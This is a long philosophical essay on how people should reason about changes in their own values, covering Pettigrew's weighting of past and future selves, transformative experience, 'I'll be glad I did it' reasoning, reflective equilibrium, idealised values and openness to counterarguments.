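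If values are opinions of this kind, a person might apply the Reflection Principle to them. This principle requires her present confidence to equal the confidence she expects, on average, to have later. If she is certain that tomorrow she will be 70 per cent confident of rain on Saturday, she should be 70 per cent confident today. Likewise, if she is sure that experience will convince her that her family matters more than her career, she should believe it now. But the principle fails when the future opinion will be no better informed. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that he will soon be confident that he is floating in outer space, but this gives him no reason to believe it now.

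So a person who foresees a change in her values needs to judge whether she will be learning something or only being affected by something, as the mushroom eater is, and this can be hard to tell. Pettigrew's Fernando, a modern case similar to the nobleman's, can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. He may by then have learned what parents owe their children, or he may only have become less generous to strangers. Pettigrew thinks that Fernando doesn't have to adopt the later opinion merely because he can predict it. A person also doesn't have to be a realist to doubt her own values, since she may only suspect that they rest on a vague or romantic picture of what they would involve. If she is unsure, she can also gain from refining them.

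Finally, a person's present values can include a wish to have different ones. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. He would still like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does, and he knows spending time with her would gradually change him. He should avoid her by his first-order values, but his metapreference is also part of what he values now. The smoker who would rather not want cigarettes is in the same position. The inequality about Gandhi's choices doesn't include such wishes, because it rests on the assumption that Gandhi cares only about what he will later do.

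The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to the view that metapreferences can settle every case of this kind. Pettigrew doubts, as Watson did, that metapreferences have any general priority, and notes that they often change along with the preferences they are about. For example, a woman might prefer to remain childless and be glad to have that preference, but if she became a parent, she would prefer being a parent and be glad of that preference instead. Asking which preferences she wants to have raises the same problem again, because her answer would change if she became a parent.

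### Giving weights to different selves

Pettigrew's own solution is to treat the person as a group of selves and to combine their values. Let U₁, U₂ and so on up to Uₙ now be the utility functions of her past, present and future selves. Each self gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The combined utility of an outcome o is

U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o).

When she isn't sure what an option will lead to, she multiplies the combined utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. She should choose the option with the highest total.

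She uses only her present beliefs for the probabilities. Pettigrew justifies treating beliefs and values differently by comparing her to someone deciding for a group. If that person uses her own best-informed beliefs, the other members can't complain, because everyone wants the group's beliefs to be true. They could complain if she counted only her own values.

His example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a conservation officer and becoming a police officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her as she is, and her values would stay the same. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she would probably come to value conformity much more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose that she is certain of all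 this and that the utilities are as follows:

| Option | Present self | Later self |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 7 |

In each row, the later self is the one she would become if she took that job. Let w be the weight of her later self and 1 − w the weight of her present self. The combined utilities are

- conservation: 6(1 − w) + 6w = 6
- police: 2(1 − w) + 7w = 2 + 5w

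The police job is better when 2 + 5w is greater than 6, that is, when w is greater than 0.8. At exactly 0.8 the two jobs are equal. With equal weights the police job scores only 4.5, so Aneri should choose conservation. If her later self has a weight of 0.9, the police job scores 6.5, so she should take it.

A simpler rule would give no weight to what Aneri's present self thinks of police work and count only how well each job would suit the person doing it. Aneri would have to join the police, because that job scores 7 and the alternative scores 6. Pettigrew thinks this makes it too easy to abandon one's values, because a person would have to accept any change, however great, that left her slightly better satisfied. The opposite rule, which gives all the weight to her present self, would make it too hard to escape values that may be narrow. A weight between 0 and 1 is a compromise between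 the two rules.

Someone could object that all this is unnecessary, because if Aneri cares about her later self, her present utilities already include that concern and she can maximise them as usual. Pettigrew replies by distinguishing the values a person has at a given time from the values she should use to make decisions. The first kind change, and we still need to know how they should determine the second. This distinction depends on treating values as real states of mind, so it would not be useful to an economist who uses utilities only to summarise people's choices.

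### What fixes the weights

The choice can depend entirely on the weights, so the theory needs to explain where they come from. In a later post on the blog Open for Debate, *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew says that something like a moral duty to one's other selves limits which weights a person may use. She must give some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them. She must also give some to her past selves if she owes them gratitude for sacrifices they made. She may be allowed to favour her present self a little. He accepts that these duties permit a wide range of weights, so Aneri might reasonably choose either job.

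Another option, suggested by Parfit's account of identity, is to give less weight to selves who are less closely connected to the present one. This would help the nobleman, whose middle-aged self shares so little with him that it might get almost no weight. But it would bring back much of the preservation argument, because the later selves who disagree most with the present self would count least.

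A person might also set the weights by how much she wants each self to count. This would be a metapreference, and her later selves might want different weights. Aneri might now give her later self a weight of 0.5, but think after becoming a police officer that 0.9 would have been right. Pettigrew's appeal to duty avoids this regress, since a duty to a future self doesn't depend on whether the present self cares about it. But people who are unsure what they owe others will probably be even less sure what they owe their future selves.

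Combining the two selves' utilities also requires putting them on a common scale, which is difficult. We can multiply all of one person's utilities by 2 without changing what she prefers, just as we can describe the same weather in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the police officer's satisfaction should be 10 on Aneri's present scale instead of 7, the police job scores 2 + 8w and becomes the better choice once w passes 0.5. If it should be 5, the police job is never the better choice. Some philosophers doubt that such comparisons make sense even between the selves of one person.

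Gandhi's pill shows how much depends on these comparisons. Suppose that refusing it scores 0 for every self, while taking it scores −100 by his present values and 1,000 by the values of a later self who would delight in killing. On Pettigrew's theory, he should then take the pill if his later self has a weight of more than 1/11, or about 0.09. A stronger pill, which made him enjoy killing more, would lower that threshold. Someone can accept this as a theory of rational choice and still hold that duties to other people forbid Gandhi to take the pill. But then those duties, rather than the theory, would explain why refusal is so obviously right.

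### Values one cannot yet appreciate

Aneri's table also depends on her knowing how much her later self would value each job. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people cannot know this for some of life's largest choices. An experience is epistemically transformative when it teaches a person something she could not have learned without having it, such as what it is like to see colour. It is personally transformative when it changes her values. Having a child may be both. A woman who has never had a child can't imagine well enough what it would be like for her, so she has no basis for assigning it the value that decision theory requires.

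Pettigrew's framework can represent some of this ignorance, because each possible state of the world includes the utilities Aneri would have in it. Suppose she thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that her values will adapt to police work and a 25 per cent chance that they will stay as they are, leaving her frustrated, with a utility of 2. Her later self's expected utility is then 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75. This is less than 6, so she should choose conservation whatever the weights. She could estimate such chances by asking serving officers how the job had changed them.

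Paul is not satisfied with this kind of answer, because a person who chooses by statistics about other people isn't choosing by her own understanding of the life she will lead. That is a real loss, though perhaps unavoidable. Paul suggests that people might instead choose such experiences to discover what the experiences are like and who they will become. That would suit a curious person, but curiosity isn't always a sufficient reason. Gandhi, for example, has no reason to find out exactly what it is like to enjoy murder.

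Agnes Callard thinks people can work toward new values, not just wait to discover them. In *Aspiration*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, the podcast she hosts with the economist Robin Hanson, she defines aspiration as the gradual, rational process of coming to value something new for its own sake. A person who makes herself enjoy exercise in order to be healthy is not aspiring in this sense, because she already values health. Nor is an ambitious person who wants a great career, because she already values that career. But someone learning to appreciate classical music has only a faint sense of what is good in it. She listens closely and tries to attune herself to its valuable features, which takes more effort than being open to liking it.

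Such a person has a metapreference that she can't yet fully justify. She wants to care about the music more than she does, for reasons to do with the music itself. In the podcast, Hanson imagines wanting to like Paris so that people won't think him unromantic. Callard says this wouldn't be aspiration, because he would be pursuing something he already valued. He resembles the smoker who wants to lose his taste for cigarettes only because a millionaire will pay him.

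Hanson doubts that aspiration changes values at all. A man who thinks he dislikes mushrooms may enjoy a sauce, learn that it contained mushrooms, and have to admit that he likes them. He would have liked them twelve years earlier if he had tried them, so he has learned a fact about himself. Callard replies that we could likewise describe a mathematics student as someone who always had the potential to know the theorem, but that this would leave out the work of learning it. She thinks people can learn what is valuable in a similar way.

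Neither account gives the music student a reason to resist the change. On Hanson's account, her basic values stay the same, so she has nothing to preserve. Her present utilities are a poor standard for judging the result if Callard is right, because she is learning to see a value that she only partly sees now. It is harder to say how she can tell whether the value she glimpses is real. Callard concedes that people can be so determined to see the value in a person or a field that they keep trying when they are getting nowhere. People can also acquire bad values this way. A lonely young man might glimpse something fine in the loyalty of a violent gang, work hard to appreciate it, and end up sharing the gang's hatreds.

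### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often try to settle such choices by asking how they will feel afterwards, but expecting to be glad of a choice doesn't always show that they should make it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should work. Her reasoning seems good. Yet a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby also knows that she would love the child and be glad she had him, and it doesn't follow that she should conceive now.

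An obvious explanation is that the girl's later gladness would be unreasonable, like that of someone whom a drug has made happy with terrible choices. Harman rejects this. A mother can accept that it would have been better to wait and still reasonably prefer that her own child exists. The mistake is to assume that a preference which will be reasonable later must be reasonable now. Harman states the assumption as a principle, Reflection for Desires:

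If a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will be in at least as good a position to judge it then, she should prefer it now.

The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom we love, so it changes over time, and the girl doesn't yet love a child who doesn't exist.

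If the girl waits instead, she will have a different child in her twenties and be glad that she waited. Harman doesn't think this is the whole problem, because it might suggest that either choice would be reasonable, and she thinks conceiving at fourteen would not be. The girl also can't just choose whichever option would make her more glad. Harman describes Mary, who is barely managing to support four children and knows that a fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary had the child, she would be intensely glad that she had him. If she didn't, she would be only mildly glad, because prudence doesn't inspire the same passion as love.

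Mary's case is awkward for Pettigrew's solution because her later self with five children would give the fifth child's existence a very high utility. If that self had enough weight, the solution would favour having him. Pettigrew can give her a low weight, but he needs a reason beyond wanting the right answer. Harman's reason is that a preference can be perfectly reasonable for the woman who will have it without supporting the choice that would produce it.

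Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is often good evidence that one should make it. She would be glad to have worked on her paper because working was already the better choice when she made it. Expected gladness isn't good evidence when it would come from misleading information, from love for someone the choice brings into one's life, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Harman illustrates the last case with a woman who is considering joining the army reserves. The woman likes her tendency to challenge authority, but knows that the army would make her tougher and more respectful, and that she would then approve of the change. Harman thinks that this future approval doesn't show that the woman should enlist. If Harman is right, Aneri's contentment as a police officer would not show that she should join the police either.

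Expected regret can be equally unhelpful when a person will regret either choice. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had.

The nobleman, on the other hand, will probably be glad either way. If he keeps his estates, he will enjoy them, because he will have lost the ideals that would have made him ashamed of them. If he gives the land away and still has his ideals, he will be proud of what he did. So he would do better to decide by thinking about the peasants.

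## How metapreferences shape moral reasoning

The nobleman has to reason about the peasants using the moral views he already has, and some of those views may conflict. He may believe that land should belong to the people who work it, and also that a father should provide for his children. To resolve the conflict he has to revise something, and what he revises depends partly on what he wants his moral views to be like. Some people want principles that hold without exception, while others want above all to keep their strongest convictions. Both are metapreferences, and they can change the conclusion of a moral argument even though they don't appear among its premises.

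### Reflective equilibrium

Many people reason about ethics by moving back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases. Suppose a woman believes that lying is always wrong, but also judges that she should lie to a murderer who asks where her friend is hiding. She might amend her principle to allow lies that prevent serious harm. She then has to check what the new principle implies about a doctor who conceals a frightening diagnosis, and may need to amend it again. John Rawls called the end of this process reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when her principles and her judgements about cases fit each other, so that neither gives her a reason to adjust the other.

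The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares reflective equilibrium to fitting a curve to data. The judgements are the data points, the principle is the curve, and philosophers disagree about how much accuracy to give up for a simpler curve. Scientists favour simple curves because they expect simpler models to be a better guide to the truth. It is less clear why a simple moral principle should be better than a complicated one. The method doesn't settle that question, or determine which judgements to keep when they conflict with a principle. Two people can therefore start with the same views, follow the method carefully and arrive at different equilibria.

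### Three people at dinner

Suppose that Ruth, Tom and Mei all believe three things:

1. A given amount of suffering matters equally wherever it occurs.
2. It is fine to eat factory-farmed pork.
3. It would be wrong to eat dogs farmed in the same way, and what would make it wrong is how much the dogs would suffer.

They then learn that pigs on factory farms suffer about as much as the dogs would. If the dogs' suffering is enough to make eating them wrong, and the same amount of suffering matters equally in pigs, then eating the pigs is wrong too. So the first and third beliefs, together with the new fact, contradict the second. Carlsmith describes a similar case, in which someone eating pork chops is horrified to hear about a man who keeps his dog in a cramped metal crate and plans to eat it, and then remembers how farms treat pigs.

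All three people know the same facts and feel surest of the second belief, because they have eaten pork all their lives without qualms. They differ only in what they most want from their moral views.

Ruth most wants consistency, meaning principles that apply to every case without exceptions. She was very sure of the second belief, but giving it up leaves her with one simple principle that covers dogs, pigs and people. She stops eating factory-farmed meat. If suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, though, it also matters in wild animals that starve in winter. She hadn't expected this conclusion, and she begins to wonder whether she ought to do something about their suffering too.

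Tom most wants to be faithful to his strong intuitions. He distrusts clever arguments against things he feels sure of, so he keeps the second belief and gives up the first. He decides that suffering matters more in creatures that share people's lives, which include dogs but not pigs. He keeps eating pork, and his new principle also lets him count his family's suffering for more than a stranger's, which the old one ruled out.

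Mei most wants to agree with people whose judgement she trusts, so she asks her sister, her old teacher and a friend who is a vet. They all think factory farming is terrible, but they blame the companies that do it and the governments that allow it rather than shoppers. They would say the same about a country that farmed dogs. Mei gives up the third belief. She keeps eating pork and starts campaigning for stricter farming laws.

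Each of them now has a consistent view, and none has overlooked a fact that the others know. Ruth can complain that Tom invented his principle to avoid changing what he eats, and Tom can complain that Ruth rejected something she knew because it conflicted with a slogan. But each complaint relies on the metapreference of the person who makes it, so neither person is likely to persuade the other.

Their metapreferences don't fully determine their conclusions, though. Tom would have reached Ruth's conclusion if he had felt surest of the first belief, and Mei would have stopped eating pork if the people she trusts had been vegetarians. It also matters why Mei wants to agree with them. If she thinks they are good judges of moral questions, their opinion is evidence, and following it is a way of reasoning about whether eating pork is wrong. If she only finds disagreement unpleasant, her reason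 is unrelated to that question, just as the millionaire's money was unrelated to smoking.

### How far consistency is optional

In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson argues that people should be ready to doubt their values because they picked them up hastily, from sources such as parents and films. He suggests that people check whether their values are consistent across different choices and times. Callard replies, much as Watson might have, that this only judges some values by another value, consistency. Hanson accepts this but thinks it harmless, since we also have to rely on some beliefs when we question others. Callard adds that finding a conflict doesn't tell a person how to resolve it. Someone who loves buying dresses but also wants space in her bedroom still has to decide which matters more to her.

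Callard is right about the resolution. Ruth wanted her principles to be simple as well as consistent. A desire to avoid contradiction can't by itself explain why she gave up pork, because Tom and Mei avoid contradiction just as well.

But avoiding contradiction is more than an optional preference, because nobody can act on contradictory policies. Carlsmith points out that someone who decides both to buy an expensive suit and not to buy it will still do only one of these things. Similarly, a person can't always give everyone equal consideration and also be especially helpful to her friends, even if she announces both policies and believes that she follows them. If Tom had shrugged and said that he didn't mind contradicting himself, he still couldn't have acted on all three of his original beliefs, because he would have either eaten the pork or left it.

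People also use "consistency" for looser qualities, such as treating similar cases alike or applying an attractive principle without exceptions. A person's way of living can lack these qualities and still be possible. Ruth's metapreference is for this looser consistency, and it needs a defence that a metapreference for strict consistency doesn't.

### Idealised values

One might hope to settle the disagreement by asking what each of the three would think under better conditions. A person's idealised values are what she would value under such conditions. Franklin and colleagues note that many fields define some version of these values, usually by imagining that the person has full information, no pressure and enough time to reflect. On these accounts, respecting a person's idealised preferences is what truly serves her interests.

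Franklin and colleagues claim that the conditions "are themselves meta-preferences". Someone who defines her real values as the ones she would have when calm already prefers to be guided by her calm self. Other people trust their emotions more, and Franklin and colleagues cite evidence that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. So even Ruth might have reason to question whether calm is an improvement.

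If they are right, it may seem to follow that idealised values can't be a neutral standard:

1. The conditions that define idealised values are metapreferences.
2. People have different metapreferences.
3. So idealised values favour some people's metapreferences over others', and can't judge neutrally between them.

The first premise is true in the sense that people prefer to judge under these conditions. But people also prefer accurate thermometers, and that doesn't make accuracy a matter of taste. The argument depends on the stronger claim that only someone's preference could justify the conditions.

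The stronger claim is least plausible for information. A man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin makes a mistake by his own standards, whatever his metapreferences are. Tom would make a similar mistake if he ate pork only because he thought pigs spent their days in meadows. Calm and time to reflect are harder to defend in this way. Tom might say that he best understands what matters at a noisy family dinner, and that an afternoon alone thinking about his principles would only confuse him. Information can't settle the dispute between the three diners, because they already agree about the facts. Their metapreferences differ about the conditions that might settle it, such as how much weight a simple principle should get.

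The argument would also matter less in practice if every reasonable set of conditions led people to the same values. A standard could then favour certain metapreferences in its definition and still give everyone the same answer. It is an open question whether reflection would lead Ruth and Tom to the same values, and neither can answer it from the definition.

### The watch and the ice cream

A moral realist can reject the stronger claim. She thinks calm and information help people see which moral claims are true, and would help even if nobody wanted to be calm or informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes David Enoch's comparison with a watch. We charge a watch's battery and clean its mechanism because there is a correct time, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. If moral judgement works similarly, the wish to judge calmly is as easy to justify as the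 wish for a working watch.

This gives the realist a neutral standard in principle, but it is hard to apply. We can't check Ruth's conclusion about pork against a separately observed moral fact, the way we can check a watch against other clocks. To find out whether calm brings people nearer to the moral truth, we have to rely on moral judgements we already trust, and Ruth, Tom and Mei trust different ones. If realism is true, at most one of their three views is wholly correct, but they still have to work out which, if any.

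Enoch uses the example of a watch to criticise anti-realists who appeal to idealised values. If a watch's reading determined the time, nobody would have a reason to charge the battery, because whatever the watch showed would be right. Likewise, if a person's desires make things valuable for her, it is unclear why improved desires should count instead of the ones she has. Enoch thinks these anti-realists have a natural reason to rely on a person's actual desires, but would often get absurd results. They get better results from idealised desires, but have no good reason to use them unless they assume that there was already a right answer to find.

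Sobel answers with a different comparison. Suppose someone wants to find out which flavour of ice cream she likes best. She might rinse her mouth between tastes, vary the order and make sure she is equally hungry each time. Although no flavour is best for her apart from how much she likes it, these precautions improve the test by giving her a more accurate idea of what eating each one is like. Sobel thinks information improves desires in general in the same way, by letting a person respond to what an option would really be like.

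His main subject is what is good for a person, but he believes the argument also applies to her reasons for acting. It gives Tom a reason to visit a pig farm before he decides about pork, and it would support the vivid imagination that Lewis's theory requires. It gives less support to the other conditions. Being calm may improve judgment, as rinsing one's mouth improves tasting. But someone who believes that strong feelings reveal what matters will think that calm distorts judgment, as the taste of toothpaste distorts the taste of food. And seeing pig farms firsthand won't help Ruth decide how simple her principles should be.

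In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch rejected Sobel's defence. But Sobel reports that Enoch concedes his criticism doesn't apply to philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary idea of value. An anti-realist can avoid the criticism by proposing such a revision. She then has to persuade people that they should use the revised idea, and what they want their values to be like will probably affect whether they agree.

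### Being wrong without moral truths

Anti-realists also wonder whether their moral views are right, though it can seem unclear what they could be wrong about. Lukas Gloor, who defends anti-realism in a series of essays, suggests that people can be wrong about their own idealised values. To define these values, he imagines a reflection procedure with two parts. The reflection environment consists of the resources available to a person, such as unlimited time and expert help. Her reflection strategy is how she uses them, including which questions she asks, which experiments she tries and when she stops.

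Gloor places strategies for moral reflection on a scale from conservative to open-minded. A conservative thinker has convictions, which are opinions she guards against change. At the extreme, she has made up her mind about everything and can gain nothing from reflection. An open-minded thinker tries to learn as much as possible before she forms any convictions, but she must eventually start forming them because reflection has to end in an answer. A realist should do this when she can see which answer is correct. Gloor thinks an anti-realist may never reach that point, because she could have all the time and information she wanted and still face one judgement call after another. He concludes that no degree of open-mindedness is right for everybody, although either extreme would be unwise for most people.

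The environment can also influence the result of moral reflection. In Gloor's example, someone who reflects in a place where all is well feels no urgency and may come to care more about protecting a future utopia than about present injustices. She might have cared more about those injustices if she had reflected among the people suffering them.

On this account, an anti-realist can be wrong about ordinary facts or about where reflection would lead her. Tom, for example, may feel certain that a month on a pig farm wouldn't change his mind when it would. An anti-realist can also reason badly because of a false belief about ethics itself. Gloor describes a person who avoids forming convictions wherever thoughtful people disagree, because she assumes that they are all looking for the same moral truth. Without that assumption, she might see no reason to hold back.

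Finally, she can be wrong to think that reflection would give her a single answer. If reading the same books in a different order would have left her with different values, her values are what Gloor calls under-defined, and no fact about her determines which set is hers. He doesn't always see this as a problem. "Athletic fitness" can mean a marathon runner's fitness or a sprinter's, and an athlete who trains for marathons needn't believe that sprinters have misunderstood fitness. She can commit to one kind or remain undecided.

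Ruth and Tom might then both be right about their own idealised values and still disagree about pork. A realist will object that the comparison with athletes understates what is at stake, because Tom's choice harms pigs, while a runner's choice of event harms nobody. Gloor can reply that Ruth is free to care about the pigs as much as any realist does, and to oppose Tom, but that she can't correctly say he has misjudged his own idealised values if he hasn't.

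### A novel that makes people selfish

Carlsmith doubts that most people have settled idealised values that anyone could be right about, because their messy mix of feelings, habits and opinions could develop in many directions. He thinks anti-realists tend to treat a person's values as though they were already hidden inside her and only had to be computed.

Elsewhere he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If idealised values require full information, perhaps she should count as having read it, which would make egoism one of her idealised values. She now thinks the novel would corrupt her, though after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Her later approval can't by itself show which judgment is right, just as the young mother's love for her child couldn't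 show that she should have conceived at fourteen.

She could try to decide whether the novel belongs in her reflection procedure in three ways, and Carlsmith finds difficulties in all of them:

- She could choose the procedure without consulting anyone's attitudes, for example by requiring full information. But information doesn't tell her how to weigh one value against another, and the order in which she acquires it may affect where she ends up.
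- She could rely on her present metapreferences about how to reflect. These may conflict, and she would be giving them authority over her other preferences without a reason, which was Watson's complaint against Frankfurt. She would also be unable to say that the procedure she now favours is a bad one.
- She could rely on the metapreferences she would have after reflecting. This is circular, and almost any procedure would pass the test. If someone brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing, because it had led her to pursue paperclips.

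Idealised values could still rule some things out. If hardly any plausible way of improving Tom's judgement would make him want to torture cats, he has good reason to think torturing cats would be a mistake for him. Eating pork is a harder case, since some improved versions of Tom might give it up and others might not.

Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their hypothetical selves as advisers. A friend worried that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, and Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject such a self. He writes that people are not bound by what they would do or feel in more ideal circumstances, because they partly make their values by choosing. Rejecting such a self seems right, but it is hard to say why if no further standard supports the choice. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete account of how such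 a choice could avoid being arbitrary.

### Why an anti-realist should examine her values

If neither a moral truth nor an idealised self has authority over Tom, he may ask why he should examine his views at all, rather than do whatever seems reasonable in each case and never look for a principle. Carlsmith takes this question seriously and is dissatisfied with two common answers.

One answer is that some people simply want tidy values, as other people want to collect stamps. Carlsmith quotes the writer Nate Soares, who says he cares about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith has already argued that strict consistency doesn't depend on anybody's preferences. On this answer, the looser kind does, so it has to be weighed against everything else a person cares about. Someone deciding whether to give all her money to charity is weighing suffering and death against her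 own life, and a liking for well-organised principles seems too slight to settle the decision.

The other answer is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Suppose the man at dinner still has his cycle of preferences, lamb ≻ fish ≻ lentils ≻ lamb, and starts with a plate of lamb. He will pay a small sum to exchange the lamb for lentils, another to exchange the lentils for fish, and a third to exchange the fish for lamb. He ends up with lamb again, but less money. Philosophers call this a money pump, and many think it shows that he should make his preferences consistent.

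Carlsmith used to like this argument more than he does now. Such sequences of trades seem to be rare in real life, and a man who sees one coming can pick a dish and stick to it. Each of the three preferences is also really his, so dropping any of them to break the cycle means acting against something he cares about, perhaps more than he cares about the money. According to the argument, breaking the cycle will get him more of what he wants, but he is still trying to decide what to want.

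Carlsmith's preferred answer is that people should examine their values to understand what they are doing and take responsibility for it. He gives the example of a slaveholder who writes that all men are created equal. Logic alone doesn't make the slaveholder free anyone, but he can use it to see that he isn't the person he believed he was. Before dinner, Ruth, Tom and Mei all had a false picture of themselves, since each claimed to hold three beliefs that no one could act on together.

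Someone like Tom could go further and ask why he feels for dogs and not for pigs. In Carlsmith's version, the diner first suspects that it is because dogs have soft fur, but then he imagines a hippo in a crate and is upset about the hippo too. He eventually finds that he feels for whichever animals his culture taught him to treat well, and that he would have ignored dogs if he had grown up somewhere that mistreated them. A realist might call this a bias, because the culture didn't choose its favourite animals by finding out the moral facts. Carlsmith thinks an anti-realist can't simply make the same criticism, since all of our sympathies come from somewhere. But Tom would now know what he had been supporting, and could ask whether he wanted to continue.

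Tom might also ask himself what upset him about the dog. If he decides it was the suffering, he may put down his fork even though he still feels nothing for pigs. Carlsmith would say that Tom then cares about pigs, because a person's values show in what moves him to act as well as in what he feels.

This answer is better than a liking for tidiness because it gives Tom a reason that concerns what he does to animals. It still depends on a metapreference, the wish to know what one's values amount to and to choose them deliberately. Carlsmith accepts that some basic motivation is needed, and that self-examination competes for time with other activities, such as jogging. The answer also doesn't guarantee that Tom will stop eating pork. He could recognize that his sympathies follow local custom, think about the pig in its crate, and decide to keep those sympathies, in which case Ruth could accuse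 him of not caring about pigs but not of failing to think about the question.

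## Openness to counterarguments

Tom has examined his values and kept them, but Ruth may still bring him an argument he hasn't considered. He might want a good argument to change his mind. Or he might want to go on eating pork whatever she says, and listen only to be polite.

### A conditional preference

Openness to counterarguments is the metapreference that a person expresses by saying "I want to give up this value if there is a good enough argument against it". Let R₁ now be the preferences Tom has while he holds some value, and R₂ the preferences he would have without it. He is open about the value if,

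given a good enough argument against it, R₂ ≻ₘ R₁.

While he still stands by the value, he probably also has the metapreference R₁ ≻ₘ R₂ for cases where no such argument exists. The two metapreferences don't conflict, because they apply in different circumstances.

In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Stuart Armstrong writes that many human metapreferences are conditional. People want to accept a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument for it, or to stop believing in a cause if acting on it leads to disaster. Some of these conditions have little to do with argument, so a metapreference can be conditional without showing openness to counterarguments. In one of Armstrong's examples, a person wants to go on believing something despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of his social group did.

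Armstrong adds that the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences is often a matter of wording. Someone who loves chocolate can say so, or can say that she loves delicious things and finds chocolate delicious. Similarly, Tom could state his openness without an "if" by saying that he wants only values that no good argument defeats.

The wording of the condition matters more. An argument can convince Tom without being good, so wanting to follow convincing arguments is different from wanting to follow good ones. The condition also covers arguments Tom hasn't met. If there is a good argument against eating pork in a book he has never opened, he already has a preference he would rather not have. "Good enough" can also mean different things for different values. Tom might change his table manners for a slight reason but demand a very strong one before breaking a promise. If he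 sets a standard that no argument could meet, though, he isn't open to counterarguments about that value.

A person who is easily persuaded gives up values in response to bad arguments as well as good ones. Being open to counterarguments is no reason to do that, so an open person who is easily persuaded may wish she were harder to persuade. A stubborn person, on the other hand, may sincerely want good arguments to persuade him and find that they don't, just as a smoker can want to lose a craving and still have it.

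A person can tolerate critics without being at all open to their arguments. A politician, for example, can defend her opponents' right to speak and listen to them courteously while hoping that nothing they say ever affects her. Her tolerance is a preference about how to treat other people, whereas openness is about what should happen to her own values.

A person may actively seek objections for reasons other than openness. A barrister, for example, studies the other side's case to defeat it. An open person has some reason to look for objections, since there may be good ones she hasn't met, but she also has other demands on her time and may reasonably wait for objections to come to her.

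### The argument from fallibility

The usual case for openness starts from the fact that people make mistakes:

1. Any of my values may be mistaken, including those I feel sure of.
2. I would rather not keep a mistaken value.
3. A good argument against a value is a sign that it is mistaken, and may be the only sign I get.
4. So I should want to give up a value if there is a good enough argument against it.

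John Stuart Mill defended the first premise in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that nearly everyone admits to being fallible, but few people think that any particular opinion they feel certain of might be wrong. They trust the opinion of their own country or church and forget that others have been equally sure of the opposite. Mill's most striking example is the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted the Christians although Mill thought him one of the best and most thoughtful of rulers. An anti-realist who agrees with Gloor can accept the premise too.

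The second premise is open to question. Gandhi will want to lose his objection to murder only if he can accept that the objection might be mistaken, and people don't think of everything they care about in this way. A mother's love for her son doesn't depend on whether there is a good argument against him, and it would be strange to call her closed-minded for that. The premise works best for moral opinions and for values that rest on further reasons, as Tom's view of pork rests on his view of whose suffering matters.

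Mill supported the third premise by arguing that people correct their errors through experience and discussion. He wrote that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Someone who refuses to hear objections can't cite the lack of good ones as evidence that she is right. But the premise also requires good arguments to come up more often against mistaken values than against sound ones, and whether they do depends on who is arguing with her.

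Mill was writing against laws and social pressure that silence other people, so his argument needs a further step to apply to a person's attitude to herself. The step seems fair, because refusing to listen cuts her off from the same corrections as silencing the speaker. Mill also argued that people who never hear their opinions challenged come to hold them as dead dogma, without understanding the grounds for them. That is a good reason to listen even when one is right, but not to want to change.

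The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar point about science. In an 1898 lecture he proposed the rule "Do not block the way of inquiry" and listed ways people break it, such as claiming to be absolutely certain or insisting that some fact is so basic that nothing could explain it. A person who says that an act is simply wrong, and that there is nothing more to discuss, comes close to the second. Yet in the same lecture series Peirce advised people to trust instinct and sentiment over reasoning in matters of vital importance. His advice is consistent if someone can examine an argument without acting on it. Tom could follow Ruth's reasoning to its conclusion and still wait a good while before changing how he treated anyone.

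### The dogmatism paradox

A puzzle about knowledge seems to show that someone who knows she is right has no reason to consider counterarguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published it in 1973. If I know that p, then p is true, so any evidence against p is misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. So once I know that p, I can disregard all future evidence against it. If Ruth knows that factory farming is wrong, she can apparently ignore every argument in its favour before she hears it.

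If I know that my car is in the car park, and my reliable colleague Doug then reports seeing a car just like mine towed away, it would be absurd to reply that his report must be misleading because I know where my car is. Harman's explanation is that new evidence can change what I know. After hearing Doug's report, I may no longer know that my car is there, and then I can't use that knowledge to dismiss what he said.

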